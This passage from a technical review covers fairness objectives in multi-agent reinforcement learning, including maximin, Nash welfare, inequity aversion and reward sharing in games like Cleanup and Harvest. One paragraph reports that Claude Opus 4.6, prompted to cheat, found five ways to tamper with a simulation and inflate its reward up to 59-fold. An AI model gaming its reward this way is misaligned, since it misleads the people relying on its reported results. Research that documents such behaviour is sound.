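for T episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The total grows with the square root of T, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. It doesn't grow with the number of people affected. The corresponding bound for Nash welfare is Õ(nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT)) for n people, and Mandal and Gan show that exponential growth in n is unavoidable there, as one would expect when the product itself can be as large as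 Hⁿ.

A second algorithm uses the moving weights and improves the maximin bound to Õ(HS√(AT)), but only under a weaker standard that compares each person's total over all episodes. A person may do badly in one episode if they do better in another.

These results apply most directly to a single decision-maker whose actions affect several people. If the decision-maker controls many agents at once, A becomes the number of joint actions. Ten agents with nine actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions at every step, so the guarantee has little practical value for a game like Cleanup.

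### One program for ten agents

Gallego avoided searching through joint actions by having language models write the plan as code. One model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a Python program that controlled all ten agents in Cleanup for 1,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, repeatedly revised the prompts, feedback and helper functions that this model used. Opus kept a revision only if it improved the target, which was either efficiency (the group's total reward per step) or the lowest return. Each combination of program-writing model and target had two runs.

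| Model writing the program | Target | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, the maximin target reduced efficiency by about 1%. The average agent earned about 316 points and the worst-off earned 290, whereas under the efficiency target the average agent earned 320 and the worst-off lost 211. With Sonnet, efficiency fell by 18%, which Gallego attributes to Sonnet's greater difficulty writing complicated coordination code.

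The difference came from how the programs assigned cleaning. In Gemini's best program for efficiency, the lowest-numbered agents always cleaned, and more of them joined in when the river was dirtier. An agent loses a point each time it fires the cleaning beam, so the permanent cleaners ended up with negative returns. Gemini's best program for the maximin target had three agents cleaning at a time and moved every agent to a new role every 50 steps. Each agent was on cleaning duty for 300 steps per episode.

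Duty rotation appeared in three of the four maximin runs. In the fourth, with Sonnet, all the agents switched to cleaning together when the waste rose above 22% and went back to picking apples when it fell below 8%. The lowest return in that run was 200, compared with 154 for the best program from Sonnet's rotation run. None of the four efficiency runs had either mechanism. The instructions given to Opus explained the maximin target but didn't mention rotation. Opus then wrote a rotation formula into the second model's prompt, so Opus largely chose the strategy and the other models mostly carried it out.

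Each condition had only two runs, and the lowest return is a noisy measure. One set-up scored 295 on one set of random seeds and 100 on another, and Opus then increased the number of test seeds. The gap between 290 and −211 is still much too large to come from that kind of noise.

The maximin target also raised the total return of a weaker model, Gemma 4 26B. Efficiency was 1.71 when Opus aimed to raise the lowest return and 0.87 when it aimed for efficiency. Gallego suggests that the maximin target led Opus to a simple, structured plan that the smaller model could follow. Each target had only one run, so this evidence is weak. In Gathering, an apple game without any cleaning, aiming for efficiency alone already gave equality of at least 0.94. A maximin target therefore seems most useful when some agents must do work that earns them no reward.

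Showing a model information about fairness can help even when fairness isn't its target. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), which describes the simpler system these experiments started from, the models were always told to maximise the reward per agent. When Gemini also saw measures such as equality after each attempt, efficiency in Cleanup rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. A low reward can mean too few cleaners or too many, and the extra measures help a model tell which is the problem. But relying on such scores is risky, because a model can raise them by cheating. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to cheat, found five ways to tamper with the simulation, some of which raised the reward as much as 59-fold while also improving the measured social outcomes.

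Since one program controlled every agent in all these experiments, an agent could not refuse its turn to clean. If the ten agents belonged to different principals, each principal could gain by having its agent skip its turn, because the agent would avoid the burden of cleaning and still eat the apples. Gallego's results show that a fair schedule can be nearly as productive as an unfair one, but selfish partners would need a reason to follow it.

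### Agents that learn separately

Earlier methods tried to teach fairness to agents with separate policies. FEN (Jiang and Lu, 2019) rewarded each agent for a high group average and for staying close to that average. SOTO (Zimmer and colleagues, 2021) gave each agent one network for its own return and another for the group's welfare. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues point out in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that FEN's rewards depend on history, which breaks the assumptions of a Markov game, and that SOTO's guarantees require idealised conditions.

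*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes RAWL·E, which adds a maximin term to each agent's own reward. After every action, a module compares the lowest well-being in the group with what it was before. The agent gains 0.4 if the minimum rose, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose a different action. Unlike inequity aversion, the module doesn't penalise gaps between agents as such.

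Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that had to eat berries to stay alive. In one version, each agent could pick berries only in its own garden plot, and some plots grew more than others, but agents could throw berries to one another. Well-being was the number of steps an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it carried. Over 2,000 test episodes, the lowest well-being averaged 10.82 with the maximin module and 7.18 without it. With the module, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and the group's total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. The worst-off agent also ate more berries, 4.50 compared with 3.79, but that difference was not statistically significant.

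The agents also developed norms, which the researchers defined as behaviours that 90% of the group had adopted. One was to throw a berry when healthy, reasonably well stocked and near a neighbour in poor condition. Agents without the module learned fewer such norms, although they too received 0.5 for throwing a berry.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the maximin term. To keep total rewards similar, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the reward for eating or finding a berry from 1 to 0.8 in the RAWL·E groups. Throwing one still earned 0.5, so sharing was relatively more attractive even without the module. The bonus is also the same size however much the minimum rises, so an agent can earn more from several small improvements than from one large one. A bonus equal to the change in the minimum would avoid this.

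Nash welfare is a less strict alternative to maximin. Mandal and Gan show that only Nash welfare and rescaled versions of it satisfy four conditions they consider basic. Maximin fails two of them. Its value can stay the same when one person gains and nobody loses, and its ranking of policies can change when each person's returns are rescaled separately. The policy that maximises Nash welfare also guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, though this guarantee weakens as the group grows.

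Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, let each agent combine its own success with its partner's. In a two-player game, a player with payoff R₁ whose partner gets R₂ maximises

log R₁ + w log R₂.

At w = 0 the player is selfish, and at w = 1 it maximises Nash welfare. Take the original Chicken game, with a partner that cooperates. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

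(1 + w) log 3 ≥ log 4 + w log 1.

Since log 1 is 0, w must be at least log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. If the players added plain payoffs instead of logarithms, the condition would be 3 + 3w ≥ 4 + w, so w would have to be at least 0.5. Logarithms lower the threshold because they increase the weight of the partner's fall from 3 to 1 relative to the player's own gain from 3 to 4.

The method requires positive payoffs, and its results depend on what constant is added to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, which has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff solves this and gives a threshold of about 0.29, but adding 10 gives about 0.55. With plain payoffs, the threshold is 2/3 whatever constant the designer adds. The constant can even change the kind of game. The products of the original payoffs are 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and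 0 otherwise, so players who maximise the product face the same coordination problem as under maximin. Adding 1 to each payoff changes the products to 16, 4 and 6, which makes cooperation dominant.

Xu and colleagues also trained seven agents with separate networks in Cleanup. When all the agents maximised Nash welfare, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 under team reward. Under team reward, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. The researchers suggest that an agent learns little from team reward about the effects of its own actions, because the reward depends mostly on what the others do. This is the lazy-agent problem, which also affects reward sharing.

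These results come from short runs, with 100-step episodes and 300,000 training steps in total, so they don't show that team reward generally fails in Cleanup. In the SocialJax experiments of Guo and colleagues, team reward worked far better in Cleanup than individual rewards did. With the more stable of the two algorithms that Xu and colleagues tested, agents gathered the most apples at w = 0.7. They did worst, on both the total and equality, at full commitment to Nash welfare (w = 1). Agents apparently learned to harvest more easily when they put some extra weight on their own return.

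The February algorithms had no proof that learning would converge. The follow-up by Xu and colleagues, published in June, provides one for a family of shared objectives closely related to the power means, which run from team reward to maximin. Each agent's weight is roughly 1 divided by its expected return raised to an exponent the designer chooses. An agent with an expected return of 2 gets five times the weight of an agent with an expected return of 10 if the exponent is 1, and 25 times the weight if it is 2. The agents update their policies one after another, each taking the earlier changes into account.

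The exact form of this procedure never lowers the shared objective and leads to an equilibrium in which no agent can improve the objective alone. In Cleanup and Harvest, the practical versions achieved higher totals and fairer outcomes than the same type of algorithm with team reward. But an equilibrium may not be the best joint plan, as with mutual defection under the maximin objective.

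## Does an aversion to unequal rewards lead agents to cooperate?

Maximin and Nash welfare give every agent a stake in the group's result. An inequity-averse agent instead pursues its own reward, minus a penalty when it earns less or more than the others. Economists proposed such penalties to explain why people turn down unfair offers and spend money to punish free-riders. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues applied them to learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

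### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, define the utility of player i in a group of n as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term, xᵢ, is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far the player is behind everyone who has more (disadvantageous inequality), weighted by α. The third adds up how far the player is ahead of everyone who has less, weighted by β. Dividing by n − 1 averages the gaps over the other players, so the penalty doesn't grow just because the group is larger.

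With two players, β = 0.5 means that a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other, because the gift costs the player $1 and narrows the gap by $2. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible in people and assume β is below 1. They also assume α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead, and they put no upper limit on α.

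An inequity-averse player ignores gaps among the other players, so two players with the same weights α and β can rank the same outcomes differently. They always agree in the special case of two players with α = 0 and β = 1, because each player's utility then equals the lower of the two payoffs, which is the maximin objective.

### Thresholds in the two payoff tables

The penalties change a player's payoffs as follows.

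| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 − 5β | 4 − 3β |
| Cooperates with a defector | −5α | 1 − 3α |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, which holds when β is at least 0.4. In Chicken the condition is 3 ≥ 4 − 3β, which holds when β is at least one third. If β meets the threshold for both players, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

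Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the weights, because cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is never more than 0, while defecting yields 1. A larger α makes cooperation riskier. With β = 0.6 and α = 0, a player should cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate at least half the time. With α = 0.5, that threshold rises to 78%.

If only one player reaches 0.4, the other will defect regardless, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt point out that having the players move one after the other can solve this problem. A selfish player who moves first should cooperate if it knows that its averse partner will copy its move, because it then gets 3 instead of 1.

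A high α can destroy cooperation in Chicken. When α is above one third, a player would rather crash and get 0 than accept 1 while its partner gets 4. If β is also below one third, defecting is better against either move, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation is dominant only if β is above one third and α is below one third.

People are close to these thresholds on average. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. Two players with exactly these weights would defect in both games, though in Chicken they would fall just short of the threshold for cooperating. But individuals differ a lot. To fit the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β above 0.5. If so, both players would be willing to cooperate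 in at least 16% of randomly chosen pairs.

### When is a fine worth paying?

In the payoff tables, α never makes cooperation more attractive. It can help only if players can act against those who are ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt study this in public-good experiments, where each unit contributed costs the player 1 and returns less than 1 to every member of the group. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the last round. But when Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let participants pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything they had.

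Inequity aversion can explain the difference. Free-riders earn more than contributors, and a contributor with a large enough α would rather pay to punish them than leave the gap as it is. Fehr and Schmidt show that one such person can be enough to keep a whole group contributing, because a credible threat of punishment deters free-riding without being carried out.

In Cleanup and Harvest, a fine costs the user 1 point and the target 50. Suppose an agent in a group of five is g points behind its target, and the other three agents have at least as much as it does. Fining the target costs the agent 1 point and also puts it 1 point further behind each of the other three, which adds a penalty of 3α/4. If g is no more than 49, the fine closes the gap completely and saves αg/4. For an agent that doesn't mind being ahead (β = 0), the fine is worth paying if

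αg/4 > 1 + 3α/4, or g > 3 + 4/α.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5. At that value, the agent gains from fining any agent more than 3.8 apples ahead of it. The agent can gain from a fine only if α is at least 4/46, or about 0.09, because one fine narrows a gap by at most 49 points. With two agents, the minimum is 1/49, or about 0.02.

The fine is far larger than the lead. A target that was 4 points ahead ends up 45 points behind the agent that fined it. If the target has the same aversion, it has a strong motive to fine that agent in return.

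### From single payoffs to running traces

A game with many steps needs a different comparison. If one agent eats an apple at one step and another agent eats one at the next, their rewards differ at both steps, although they have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent j's trace at step t is

eⱼ(t) = d · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

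where rⱼ(t) is its latest reward and d is slightly below 1. The agent then learns from a modified reward:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Every agent sees every other agent's trace at every step, so rewards must be visible to all and comparable between agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) drops this assumption by making apples worth more to some agents than to others.

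The best β that Hughes and colleagues found was 0.05, far below the thresholds of 0.4 and one third, but the penalty applies again at every step until the trace fades. If d is 0.95, an apple contributes 1 to the trace at the first step, 0.95 at the next, then about 0.90, and so on, for a total of about 20. An agent that stays ahead of everyone else therefore incurs a total penalty of about 20β for that apple. At β = 0.05, this penalty is about 1 and cancels the apple's entire reward, so a somewhat larger β could stop an agent from eating at all.

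### The original experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window around itself and learned separately using A3C, an algorithm in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. They expected agents averse to being ahead in reward to change their own behaviour, and agents averse to being behind to change others' behaviour by fining them.

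In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead led two of the five agents to regularly clean large amounts of waste, and the group's total return rose far above that of selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. However, most of the group had to share this aversion, since selfish members could exploit those that had it. Aversion to being behind didn't help, because a fine may interrupt a free-rider but doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

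In Harvest, the results were reversed. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, they did only slightly better than selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty for being ahead was a noisy signal for learning restraint, because it depended on how the apples were arranged at the time. Aversion to being behind improved the total return much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for taking too much, and they learned to leave apples on the trees. But Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient", because each fine reduces the group's total return by 51 points, the reward for 51 apples.

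This pattern fits the motives Guo and colleagues identified, greed in Cleanup and fear in Harvest. A penalty for being ahead makes exploiting a cooperator less attractive, but it doesn't protect an agent against a partner who takes the last apple. Fines give some protection by making that less rewarding.

Hughes and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in separate rooms, modelled on experiments in which one person decides how much money to give another. Agents averse to being ahead pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other agent, although this could only lower their own reward. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that removed the other agent's uneaten apples without gaining any themselves. This is levelling down, which the formula rewards when an agent can close a gap only by destroying something.

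### Early feedback

A selfish learner in Harvest gets an immediate reward for stripping a patch, but the resulting losses build up over the rest of the episode, so learning to connect the two is hard. Inequity aversion shortens the delay because an agent that takes too much soon gets ahead of the others and receives a penalty or a fine.

To test whether this timing mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup and the penalty for being behind in Harvest. In both cases the benefit disappeared. A delayed penalty still reduces the total reward from selfish behaviour, so an agent that could trace each penalty to its cause would have had much the same reason to cooperate, but these agents evidently couldn't. The test shows that the thresholds for a single payoff table can't predict on their own whether learners will cooperate. It doesn't show that changed incentives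 are unimportant, since delaying the penalty also makes the new incentives harder to learn.

### Results with newer learners

Two later papers reran the method with other learning algorithms. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Their main Cleanup test was harder than the original because the cleaning beam failed half the time. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with PPO, a more recent and widely used algorithm, and let them see the whole map. The table gives the group's average total return per episode.

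| Experiment | Agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup, Wei and colleagues | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| Harvest, Wei and colleagues | 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | 313 | 345 |
| Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

The Cleanup result holds in small groups with PPO. With five agents, inequity aversion nearly quadrupled the total return and raised the lowest return from 5 to 96. After trying many combinations of weights, Mohamed and colleagues settled on α = 0 and β = 0.03 for groups of three and seven. This supports the original finding that aversion to being ahead is what helps in Cleanup. With seven agents, though, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

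In the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained, inequity aversion made rewards more equal but hardly increased production. In seven of ten runs, one agent still did nearly all the cleaning. Rewards became more equal mostly because the free-rider left more apples for the cleaner. Wei and colleagues say their averse agents compared rewards at the previous step, so the agents may not have used the long traces of the original method. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn in a four-agent version of Cleanup because they still relied too heavily on their individual rewards.

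The Harvest result looks much more fragile. A total of −1,935 means that the seven agents hit one another at least 38 times per episode on average. The average varied enormously between runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the loss, but the agents in the other runs also earned almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues had chosen the weights that scored best in three trial runs, so the poor result suggests that the method is unstable as well as harmful. Retaliation is a plausible cause, because all seven agents were averse and each fine gives its target a reason to fire back. These runs don't directly contradict the finding that one averse agent can discipline four selfish ones, because Mohamed and colleagues didn't test that case.

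They also found a weakness in the traces, which count only past rewards. An agent that has been cleaning looks poor even when apples are about to grow for it. Agents with a strong penalty for being ahead then stop eating, and in the trial runs some groups harvested nothing. As a remedy, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent also consider what the others could expect to earn next. They tested this in agents that had to estimate the others' rewards instead of seeing them. In five-agent Cleanup, the total return roughly doubled, to 1,353, and the lowest individual return was 252. Every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. But when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiments, the remedy reduced the return to zero because the agents misjudged one another's prospects.

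Agents can also compare contributions instead of rewards. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents in Cleanup are penalized mainly for having a worse reputation than their peers, and reputation depends on how much each has contributed. By this measure, an agent that cleans is ahead even if it has eaten few apples.

### Aiming for a ratio

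Social value orientation is a related preference from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target ratio between the others' average reward and its own. They express the ratio as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent maximises its own reward minus w · |θ* − θ|, where θ* is the target and w is the weight of the preference. A target of 0° is selfish, because the angle is 0° when the others get nothing. At 45° the agent aims to earn the same as the others' average, and at 90° it aims for the others to have everything. The angle depends only on the ratio, so returns of (1, 1) and (100, 100) are equally good matches for a 45° target.

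In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 45° target creates the same coordination problem as inequity aversion. Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection brings a penalty, so both are equilibria once w is large enough. Some later papers, including those by Wei and colleagues and by Mohamed and colleagues, use the name "social value orientation" for a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and the others' rewards. This sum has no target ratio, and an agent that maximises it always gains when others earn more.

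McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew random groups of five for each episode. They used Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

| Target | Total return in Harvest | Total return in Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| 45° (equal) | 666 | 1 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |

Agents that aimed for equality did barely better than selfish ones. In Cleanup, agents with a 45° target came close to perfect equality, but they all earned almost nothing. Altruistic populations earned much more in total, but a few agents collected most of the reward. In Cleanup, populations with a range of targets averaging 75° earned even more, with a total of 1,939.

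The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 45° target, because McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only altruistic populations. Grouping agents at random may also have made cooperation harder. Hughes and colleagues always trained each agent with the same four partners, so two agents in a group could settle into the role of cleaner.

### Closing gaps and creating rewards

Wei and colleagues separated concern for others from concern for equality with their own method, which scores each agent by a weighted power mean of its return and its partner's. One setting controls the weight on the partner's return, and the other controls how much inequality lowers the score. In Cleanup, agents cleaned more when they gave their partner more weight, but equality fell sharply when they gave their own returns almost no weight. A stronger preference for equality didn't significantly change total cleaning,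 but it spread both the work and the rewards more evenly. In Harvest, concern for the partner stopped the agents from stripping the orchard, while a preference for equality made no significant difference unless it was extreme.

Mohamed and colleagues found a similar division in five-agent Cleanup. Agents whose reward rose with the others' earnings reached a total return of 1,530, compared with 964 for inequity-averse agents. However, the worst-off agent in the first group got nothing, compared with 96 in the inequity-averse group. Penalizing unequal rewards is therefore better for sharing out work than for increasing the amount done. It increases production mainly when the quickest way to reduce inequality is to create something for the others, as cleaning does.

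Aversion to being behind is useful only when agents can punish one another, and the group's loss depends on the size of the fine. If the fine were 5 points instead of 50, an agent with α = 5 that is 4 points behind its target would still gain from giving up 1 point to impose it. The group would then lose 6 points per fine instead of 51, and the target would have less reason to retaliate. A fine of 5 might deter less, but it would still be more than the apple was worth.

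## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays?

Reward sharing transfers reward between agents, which gives each a stake in what the others earn, whereas fines deter free-riding by destroying reward. The more an agent gives away, the less it gains by defecting, so a designer needs to know how much an agent can keep and still do better by cooperating.

### The threshold in small games

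Suppose each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If agent i earns Rᵢ, it ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ,

where the sum covers the other agents. At s = 1 the agents are selfish. At s = 1/n they all end up with the group's average, which is the team reward.

With sharing, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets the following.

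| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 5 − 5s |
| Defect | 5s | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5s, which means s < 0.6. Against a defector, it is better if 5 − 5s > 1, which means s < 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant when s is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so a little sharing turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a version of Chicken. In the original Chicken game, defecting against a cooperator yields 4s + (1 − s), and cooperation is dominant when s is below 2/3.

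Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this limit the game's self-interest level. It is at least 1/n in any game where cooperating always raises the group's total, because at s = 1/n every agent gains whenever the total rises.

The modified Chicken game, where a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 1, violates that condition, and its limit of 0.4 is below one half. If each agent gives half of its reward to the other, both get 3.5 when one defects, so this outcome scores higher than mutual cooperation even under the maximin objective.

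Larger groups usually have to share more. In a linear public goods game, each of n agents has 1 unit that it can put into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by k, which is more than 1 but less than n, and pays the result out equally. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and brings every agent k/n. After sharing, the contributor's net gain is

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s,

so contributing pays only if s is below k/n. With k = 2, five agents can each keep up to 40% of their reward, but a hundred agents can keep only 2%.

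Cooperation can also come in stages. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, consider a fund whose returns diminish. Suppose there are five agents, and the fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by 3 and the rest by 1.5. The agents contribute the first part once s falls below 0.6, but the rest only once s falls below 0.3.

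### When a change of objective is enough

The thresholds are the same whether agents transfer reward or only value one another's reward. But if they don't transfer it, a principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still gain by switching to a selfish agent, which gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator.

Large enough real transfers remove that temptation, but Willis and colleagues assume that the parties have a currency they all value equally and a binding agreement, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the payments automatically. They also point out that a player in Chicken who expects its partner to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign such an agreement.

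A changed objective can be enough when nobody is tempted to exploit a cooperator. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players get 2 each if they hunt together, while a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose a player who hunts alone gets −2. A selfish player who expects its partner to hunt with probability p should then hunt only if

2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 1,

so p must be at least 0.75. A player who cares equally about both payoffs also counts the harm to its partner if the partner hunts alone. This lowers its threshold to 0.375.

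Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove that when either player gives more weight to the other's payoff, more starting beliefs lead both to hunt. In their experiments with the payoff table, one agent that gave weight to its partner's payoff helped nearly as much as two. A principal who cares only about their own payoff still gains from using such an agent, because a selfish partner also prefers to hunt once it expects the agent to hunt.

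The effect was less reliable in larger groups. With five players, one prosocial agent helped a lot if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little influence if everyone played with everyone else. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's benefit, coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, where the partner does have a reason to defect.

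### Estimates for Harvest and Cleanup

Cleanup and Harvest have no small payoff table from which to calculate a threshold, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They used the versions in the Melting Pot test suite, called Clean Up and Commons Harvest, with seven agents in each game. Each agent learned separately with PPO.

In the first phase of training, the agents learned to maximise their own rewards while the researchers increased the group from one agent to seven. In Harvest, groups of up to four preserved the apples, but larger groups stripped the orchard. In the second phase, the researchers lowered s step by step and continued training the same agents. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because if they learn to cooperate, agents with other starting points probably will too.

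For each value of s, the researchers averaged the group's total return over five runs. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, to find which averages were significantly lower than the highest one at the 10% level. Their estimate was the largest s whose average was not significantly lower. The table shows the results near the threshold.

| Fraction kept | Total return in Harvest | Total return in Cleanup |
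| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. With a full team reward, the level would be 0.14 for each of the seven agents. At s = 0.29, an agent gets 29% of the reward from each apple it eats and about 12% from each apple another agent eats, so an apple it eats is still worth about two and a half times as much to it as one eaten by another agent.

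The Harvest estimate is fairly convincing because the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Cleanup estimate depends on the significance level. The total at 0.29 was lower than the best total (p = 0.06), so the more common 5% level would have given the same range as in Harvest. With only five runs per value, there is little evidence that Cleanup requires more sharing.

The estimates also depend on how well the agents learn. In Harvest, one agent trained alone gathered more than all seven reward-sharing agents combined. With a full team reward, every agent would have been better off if one had followed that solo policy while the other six stood still. In a separate test, agents that had only played alone before learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, although they took longer to learn. Agents without selfish habits may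 therefore need to share less.

### When sharing doesn't help

Sharing reduced the total return slightly in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow.

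Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was in each agent's own long-term interest, even though red looks like the selfish choice, because an agent that eats green gains again when others eat the ones that grow later. The agents had learned this while the group was small, when each green mushroom was worth more to each of them. With only two agents, the eater gets a full point for a green mushroom, the same as for a red one. Agents that started in the full group of five ate almost only red mushrooms.

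The problem in this game was therefore short-sighted learning, and sharing probably made the best selfish strategy harder to find. The game also didn't meet the researchers' definition of a social dilemma, because total reward was highest when one of the five agents used the more selfish policy. Poor results from selfish learners alone don't show that the agents' interests conflict.

### Equal rewards and unequal work

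In a recorded run of Cleanup before reward sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' rewards.

Such an agent can do reasonably well if the transfers are real. If s is 0.25 and the other six agents collect 4,613 points in equal amounts, the cleaner receives about 577 points and each of the others about 673. If the agents only value one another's rewards without transferring any, the cleaner's principal gets nothing. Even a real transfer leaves the cleaner's principal worse off if cleaning uses resources that the reward doesn't count, such as computing time.

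Agents trained on team reward often divide the work unequally. In the two-agent Cleanup experiments by Wei and colleagues, all ten runs with team reward ended with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding, just as with selfish agents. This specialisation wasn't efficient, as the team-reward pairs earned about 180 points per episode, compared with 310 for the researchers' own method, which combines concern for the partner with a preference for equality. Both methods led to about the same amount of cleaning, but both agents usually took part under the researchers' method.

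### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal sharing wastes reward on agents that have no influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent choose how much to give to each of the others. They use a linear programme to find the best scheme:

maximise z, subject to every agent keeping at least z of its own reward and no agent gaining by defecting, whatever the others do.

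Suppose n agents form a ring. Defecting earns an agent 1 point, while cooperating gives 3 points to the next agent. If each agent shares part of its reward equally among all the others, an agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting only if each keeps no more than 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 60% for three agents and 25% for ten. If each agent instead shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep up to 75% in a ring of any size. At 75%, an agent that defects keeps 0.75 of the point it earns but loses 0.75 points, a quarter of the 3 points the next agent would have received, so it breaks even.

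How much targeted transfers help depends on the game. In a three-agent example with irregular payoffs, they raised the fraction of its reward each agent could keep from 0.364 to 0.487. They bring no improvement when each agent's cooperation benefits all the others equally.

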